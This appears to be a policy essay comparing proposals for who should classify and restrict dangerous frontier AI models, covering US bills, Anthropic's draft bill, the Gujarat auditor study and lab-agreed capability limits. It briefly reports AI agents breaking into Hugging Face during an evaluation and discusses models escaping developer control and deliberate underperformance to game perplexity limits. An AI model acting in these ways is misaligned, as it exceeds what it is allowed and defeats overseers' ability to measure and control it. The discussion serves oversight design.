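The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The framework leaves room for such choices. According to Axios, it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and it divides the review among various officials. Dividing the review makes it harder for one official to bend the result, but also harder to know whom to hold responsible.

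Officials need some discretion, because a fixed rule would miss dangers that nobody foresaw. From outside, a sincere emergency order can look the same as a punishment. Five kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart:

- Officials treated comparable models differently without a technical reason.
- They skipped or overruled their own experts.
- They demanded concessions that had nothing to do with the danger.
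- They acted just after a political dispute or a donation, with no new finding about the model.
- Messages or testimony revealed their motive.

The evidence about the June order against Anthropic is mixed. Officials left comparable models alone, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. But the officials acted on a new finding from another company. They also soon got OpenAI to limit a launch, even though OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

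With so few cases, counting them will not soon show whether officials are targeting a company the president dislikes. Suppose ten models are equally dangerous, three of them come from such a company, and officials restrict two of the ten. If officials chose at random, the probability that both models came from that company would be 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%. Even a completely one-sided pattern could therefore be chance, so investigators would also need the government's reasons and test results.

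An agency can also favour its own mission without pressure from a president or a company. The DEA both schedules drugs and enforces the drug laws, and a stricter schedule gives its agents more power. In 1986, its own administrative law judge recommended putting MDMA, or ecstasy, in Schedule III, but the head of the agency chose the stricter Schedule I. The next year, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not treat a lack of FDA approval as proof that a drug had no accepted medical use. The agency reconsidered and returned MDMA to Schedule I in 1988.

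That history is consistent with bias, but the agency may simply have believed that MDMA was dangerous. Its long push for tighter control of hydrocodone was probably right, although it also served the agency's interests. The NSA's interest in using the models it classifies deserves similar scrutiny, but it doesn't by itself show that the NSA's threshold is wrong.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

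The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, entered a reformed system in 2009:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Other factories reported paying around 24,000, often less than proper measurements would have cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
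- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that only 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but in the repeat measurements, 59% did.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
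|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, which makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted better auditors.

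Factories in the reformed system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of all factories that met the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so a factory slightly above the limit had little reason to clean up even when its auditor reported its pollution accurately.

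Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years if auditors and the people checking them began to collude.

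### Would the same reform work for AI?

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire their own auditors, so, like Gujarat's factories, they will choose and pay the people who check them. AI developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign an evaluator to each model. An evaluator could then find that a model belongs in the high tier without risking the loss of a client.

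Random rechecks would deter developers from secretly paying evaluators to file false reports. Suppose an evaluator caught filing a false report would lose $500,000 in future fees. If a second team rechecks one report in five and always detects a false one, filing a false report costs the evaluator $100,000 on average. If the second team detects only half of the false reports it rechecks, the average cost falls to $50,000, and a developer could more easily offer enough to make lying worthwhile.

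Detection is the harder part for AI. Auditors in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment as the colleges, but two honest teams can disagree about a model's ability to help with a weapon because one is better at eliciting that ability. A bonus for matching a second team's result could therefore punish the more skilled evaluator. It would be safer to pay a flat fee and have a panel examine large disagreements, at least until evaluators know how much honest results vary.

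There are also fewer evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while few outside groups have the staff and access to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. In 2023, Google raised a related concern that individual testers would learn the secrets of several competing companies. Random assignment would make that more likely, so evaluators would need strict confidentiality rules.

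### Reasons, job moves and courts

Gujarat's old audit system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. They still filed false reports, because the factory chose and paid them and hardly anyone repeated their measurements. Formal rules may therefore achieve little if auditors are still paid by the companies they audit and their work still goes largely unchecked.

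Governments could bar officials from joining a company they had recently classified, which would address a real problem. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in a 2018 study that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The interviews by Wei and colleagues include the example of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have covered Mistral. But a long ban would make it even harder for governments to recruit AI specialists. A shorter ban, combined with higher public salaries and a rule that officials withdraw from cases involving a possible employer, would sacrifice less expertise.

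Published reasons help when outsiders can test them. Gujarat's auditors filed detailed reports in a standard format, but many of the numbers were false. An AI agency that publishes its reasons should also let a second team with security clearance repeat the classified tests, and publish whether that team agreed.

Courts can force a government to explain itself, which makes them most useful against political abuse. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model. But the MDMA case shows that an agency can lose in court and then reach the same result with better reasons. A developer may also fear suing officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release. Congress could reduce that problem by giving customers a clear right to sue too. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order.

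## Which ways of dividing the decision have been proposed?

Nearly every current proposal takes at least one of the five decisions away from developers and gives it to a government agency, a court, a hired verifier or a group of rival companies.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills in the US Congress would give the government a power designed specifically to block dangerous models. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, it used export powers that Congress had not written for that purpose. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bills would all create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department that sets up evaluations of advanced models and can stop a release. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

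Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the introduced version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. Congress would therefore choose the criterion and the threshold, and a model would be covered as soon as its compute passed that threshold, without an official naming it. Higher tiers, for "large" and "very large" developers, depended on how much a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months.

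Private, government-licensed bodies called independent verification organisations would do the testing. They would monitor risk continuously and report at least twice a year to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* reports that the July version also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside its developer.

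The main argument for FRONTIER is that it can keep up with the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill relies on licensed verifiers instead of technical standards fixed in law, which would soon be out of date. But the LessWrong post objects that the July version created an office in a single line and then gave it heavy duties. The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards, so a lot would depend on what each verifier considers safe.

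Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and the government would not have to discover a problem before it could act. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) pointed to social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves.

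The drawback is that every covered release would have to wait. Suppose five developers each launch a model every two weeks, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026. The regulator would receive about 130 applications a year. A team that takes 30 days per application can handle about 12 a year, so the regulator would need 11 teams. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, enough for about three people per team. Reviewing related models together or exempting weaker ones would reduce the load, but the regulator would then have to decide which models qualify.

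The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government staff inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

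Testing before internal use is the draft's greatest strength. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a check only before public release would have come too late. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

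Their main objection is to the timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could by then reach today's capabilities with about a fifteenth of the compute. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may also come to share the company's views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations at power plants to other sites after several years for this reason, and an AI agency could do the same.

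### Appeals, and the bills' chances

A developer that a decision went against under any of these bills could normally sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law on agency decisions, anyone harmed by a final decision can challenge it in federal court unless Congress has ruled that out. The judge reviews whether the agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds, but doesn't decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. Someone who thinks a decision is too lenient would find it harder to sue, because federal courts require a concrete injury and the fear of a future attack is hard to present as one.

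None of the three bills is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of the revised version, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The sponsors of SAFE published their outline, also on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to another Targeted News Service release. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the current versions.

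The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

Senators negotiating a separate bill disagreed about who should run the safety tests, Stan (2026) reports in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who was in talks with the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, wanted developers to work with government experts. The negotiators agreed that developers should be required to design their products to prevent catastrophe, and that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September, and Hashim and colleagues don't count their bill among the serious ones on the table in December.

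### Should the government run the tests?

The Washington Examiner piece argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Several verifiers could try different methods, and a bad method would not bind the whole industry. If CAISI ran every test, its first attempt might become the standard before anyone knew whether it worked.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on another proposed framework, argues instead that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a rule requiring CAISI to check each model before release would be effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

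How the decision can be divided depends heavily on the number of developers. Chemical regulators leave the first classification to suppliers because they face more than 100,000 substances, but a government could plausibly put a resident team in each of five AI companies. It could also pay outsiders to invent new tests and have its own staff do the final measurement, so the lack of good tests doesn't determine who should run them.

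### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine. The spokesperson told AFP that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep up strong security (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, New Vision, 2026).

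According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

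Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of these kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce could not then block the model on its own. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

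Under this unusual allocation, Congress would set the threshold, private evaluators would measure models against it, and a judge would make the most important decision, whether to stop the model. The best argument for it is the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. If Commerce had needed a court order, it would have had to show a judge why the jailbreak was dangerous, and Anthropic could have answered with its finding that other public models wrote the same exploit code. The public would probably also have learned more about the evidence.

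Critics object most to the evaluators and the court. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but it could still hire a different evaluator next time. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were lenient partly because the companies they audited could choose them.

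The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, but only the developer's lawyer could point to a list in the statute.

Hashim's criticism of the draft's rigidity seems to me the most serious, because it affects every later model.

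Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. If the tests turned out to be poor, only Congress could fix them. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, automated research and models that escape containment.

Anthropic had an interest in limiting the power that officials had just used against it, and Hashim thinks the June order prompted much of the draft. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has since said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Only a member of Congress can introduce the draft, and none of the three current bills follows the draft's court procedure.

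| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside companies | Self-certified evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| Who can stop a release | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Role of the courts | Review afterwards, unless Congress rules it out | Review afterwards, unless Congress rules it out | Review afterwards, unless Congress rules it out | Decision beforehand |
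| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Mostly lapse for frontier AI |
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in committee; revised version summarised | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft | Leaked; Anthropic is revising part of it |

### A second opinion for the NSA

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director set the cyber threshold. Mingyan Liu, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), reads the order as also letting the director decide which models meet it, and objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake.

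Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate suitable federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres are non-profit bodies that work for the government under long-term contracts, and candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The proposal would mainly change who does the measuring, since the president's choice of criterion and the NSA's threshold would stay as they are.

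These centres already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and contracts with the agencies concerned, so the government could get a second opinion while keeping its benchmark classified. They also can't easily take money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and an agency authorises it. But cloud companies normally hire their own FedRAMP assessors, so Liu's version would be more independent of industry than FedRAMP is.

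It would be less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already sponsors several of them. If the department wanted a particular answer about a company it was in dispute with, a centre that depends on the department's contracts might hesitate to disagree. Having another agency choose the assessor, or letting the centre report a disagreement to Congress, would reduce this risk. Liu concedes that an extra assessor also takes time and money.

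The proposal would add some openness about who gets early access to covered models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for these "trusted partners" after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. A power company, for example, could then find out how to qualify. A developer that thought its model was wrongly labelled would still have nowhere to appeal.

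### Private verifiers under a public licence

The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary form of private regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and check whether developers meet them. A developer that opted in and earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The government would audit the private organisations and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored violations.

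The private bodies would make most of the five decisions. They would choose what to measure, set the standard, run the checks and issue the certificate, while the government would decide which bodies were fit to do this. FRONTIER adopts the licensed verifiers but makes the checks compulsory.

Private bodies can pay market salaries for specialists and rewrite a test without waiting for a new rule or a vote. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. In his endorsement of FRONTIER, published by Capitol Releases, he argues that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work for a technology that is so hard to measure.

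The danger is that developers will shop for a lenient verifier. This can happen even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model belongs in the high tier, and each of five verifiers has an 80% chance of noticing. If the government assigned one verifier at random, the model would slip through 20% of the time. If the developer could quietly consult all five and use only the most favourable result, the model would slip through whenever at least one of them missed the problem:

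1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The calculation assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same tests, they would tend to miss the same models, and the developer would gain less by shopping around.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the risk of letting companies choose who assesses them. Companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that rated more strictly than its competitors could expect to lose business. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Shopping for favorable ratings was only part of the reason, since the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated a fall in house prices.

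Ball relies on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence. That threat may be weak if there are only a few verifiers, because closing one would leave its clients without a certificate, and the others wouldn't have enough staff to take over its work. A simpler remedy is to make developers register each assessment before it starts, so that they can't hide results they don't like. Assigning verifiers to developers at random would go further, but it would remove most of the competition that Freedman wants.

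Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but it also removes some of the legal consequences of a wrong certificate. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, would mean developers faced consequences for neglecting their other duties. Ball's exchange therefore makes sense only if the verifiers are strict enough to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would.

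### Covering developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested applying the rules to large AI companies, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development, instead of deciding model by model. A legislature would choose the measure and the threshold. A company whose accounts showed that it had reached the threshold would be covered automatically, and courts would settle disputes.

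Placing duties on companies rather than on individual models avoids several problems that weaken compute thresholds. A covered company can't escape its duties by distilling a large model into a smaller one or by doing more of the computing when the model answers a question. Regulators also don't have to decide whether two products count as the same model. And the duties can cover conduct inside the company, such as poor security or a reckless experiment, before there is a finished model to classify. All of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably have come from a covered company, even though Anthropic says most of them used fewer than 10^26 operations.

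The main gap in coverage is small developers. If the computing needed to reach a capability costs $600 million this year and methods become six times more efficient each year, it will cost about $100 million next year and $17 million the year after, at constant chip prices. A company could then build an equally dangerous model while spending far too little to be covered. A small firm could also download a capable open model and fine-tune it to add a dangerous skill. FRONTIER's 36-month accounting period would also delay coverage of new companies. One that spent $50 million a month would need 20 months to pass a $1 billion threshold.

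How much the gap matters depends on what the rules are for. New dangers will usually appear first at the companies that spend most, and by the time smaller ones catch up, defenders may have had a year or two to prepare. But society can't adapt as quickly to an ability like designing biological weapons, so small developers remain a serious problem there. FRONTIER addresses part of this problem by combining the two criteria. It covers any developer with a model above 10^26 operations and puts larger spenders in higher tiers.

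Coverage by developer also leaves somebody to decide which of a covered company's models need biology filters or must be kept in-house, which is the hardest question. An accountant can establish that OpenAI is a large developer, but labeling Astra Critical required testing what the model could do.

### Limits agreed among laboratories

Hashim and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November 2026 for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

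OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester hides each next word, looks at the probability the model gave to the word that actually came, and combines the results:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

Suppose the model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

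This measure is appealing because it is a single number that any laboratory can calculate in the same way for the same text. It improves smoothly as models grow, so companies could see a limit coming and prepare for it, whereas scores on a cyberattack test may stay near zero for years and then jump. An agreement among a few leading developers could also take effect long before Congress passed anything, and it would ease Anthropic's worry that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to less careful ones.

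Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he objected that much of what makes recent models capable comes from reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture. He also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

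The objection about gaming is especially strong because a limit would give developers a reason to make their models score worse. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, so testers look for models trained on the answers. Under a limit, a developer could leave the kind of text used in the test out of training, or stop the first stage of training early and make up the difference later. Testers would then have to detect underperforming models, which is harder than spotting a leaked answer.

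Kaplan works for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but these objections don't depend on Anthropic's interests, and the company gave its rivals useful information by publishing its figures. The objections also apply more to the measure than to the idea of a limit. Companies could agree on a set of capability tests, though this would be less simple than using one number.

Such an agreement would leave all five decisions with the companies unless they chose to involve someone else. A company could accuse a rival of breaking its promise, but it would need access to the rival's models to prove it. Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking competition law, so they would probably want a government's approval. SAFE offers a compulsory alternative, in which CAISI could limit the growth of capabilities and send its own evaluators to check that companies comply.

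### How the designs score

The scores below are my judgements, and I assumed that each design works roughly as its supporters intend. Adding them up would be misleading, because a country that fears a rushed release will care more about independence than one that fears losing its AI industry.

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Consistency | Open to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
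| Pure self-classification | Good: OpenAI tightened controls on Astra within days | Fair: knows the model best, but attackers less well | Poor: the company sells what it classifies | Poor: each company writes its own thresholds | Poor: no outsider can change the label |
| Government evaluators inside companies (SAFE) | Fair: staff are on site, but most measures start after 18 months | Good: inside access plus government intelligence, if the agency can recruit | Fair: no stake in sales, but exposed to political pressure | Good: one agency applies one set of standards | Fair: courts can review, usually after the decision |
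| Approval before release (MONITOR) | Poor: every covered release waits | Fair: depends on a small pool of verifiers | Fair: officials decide, but on evidence from private tests | Fair: one approver, several testers | Fair: courts can review, usually after the decision |
| Licensed private verifiers (FRONTIER, Ball) | Good: verifiers can change tests without a new law | Good: they can pay specialists' salaries | Fair: a licence can be lost, but developers may shop around | Poor: verifiers may use different tests | Fair: a developer can seek another opinion, but the public can't |
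| Court order before a block (Anthropic's draft) | Poor: a judge must rule first | Poor: evaluators need no licence, and judges aren't specialists | Fair: the judge is neutral, but developers may pay the evaluators | Fair: rulings set precedents, but tests may differ | Good: the developer gets a full hearing first |
| Research centres check for the NSA (Federation of American Scientists) | Fair: an extra step, with staff already under contract | Good: cleared specialists with experience in cybersecurity | Fair: free of developers' money, but dependent on the Pentagon's | Good: one benchmark for every model submitted | Poor: the threshold is secret and nobody hears appeals |
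| Coverage by developer (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Good: new models are covered at once | Poor: accounts don't show what a model can do | Good: auditors can check spending against other records | Fair: one rule for all, but equal models can be treated differently | Good: the threshold is public and courts can apply it |
| Limits agreed among laboratories | Fair: no law needed, but rivals must agree | Fair: the companies know their models, but perplexity misses much of their ability | Poor: the companies police themselves | Fair: one yardstick, on which unequal models can score the same | Poor: outsiders have no way to object |
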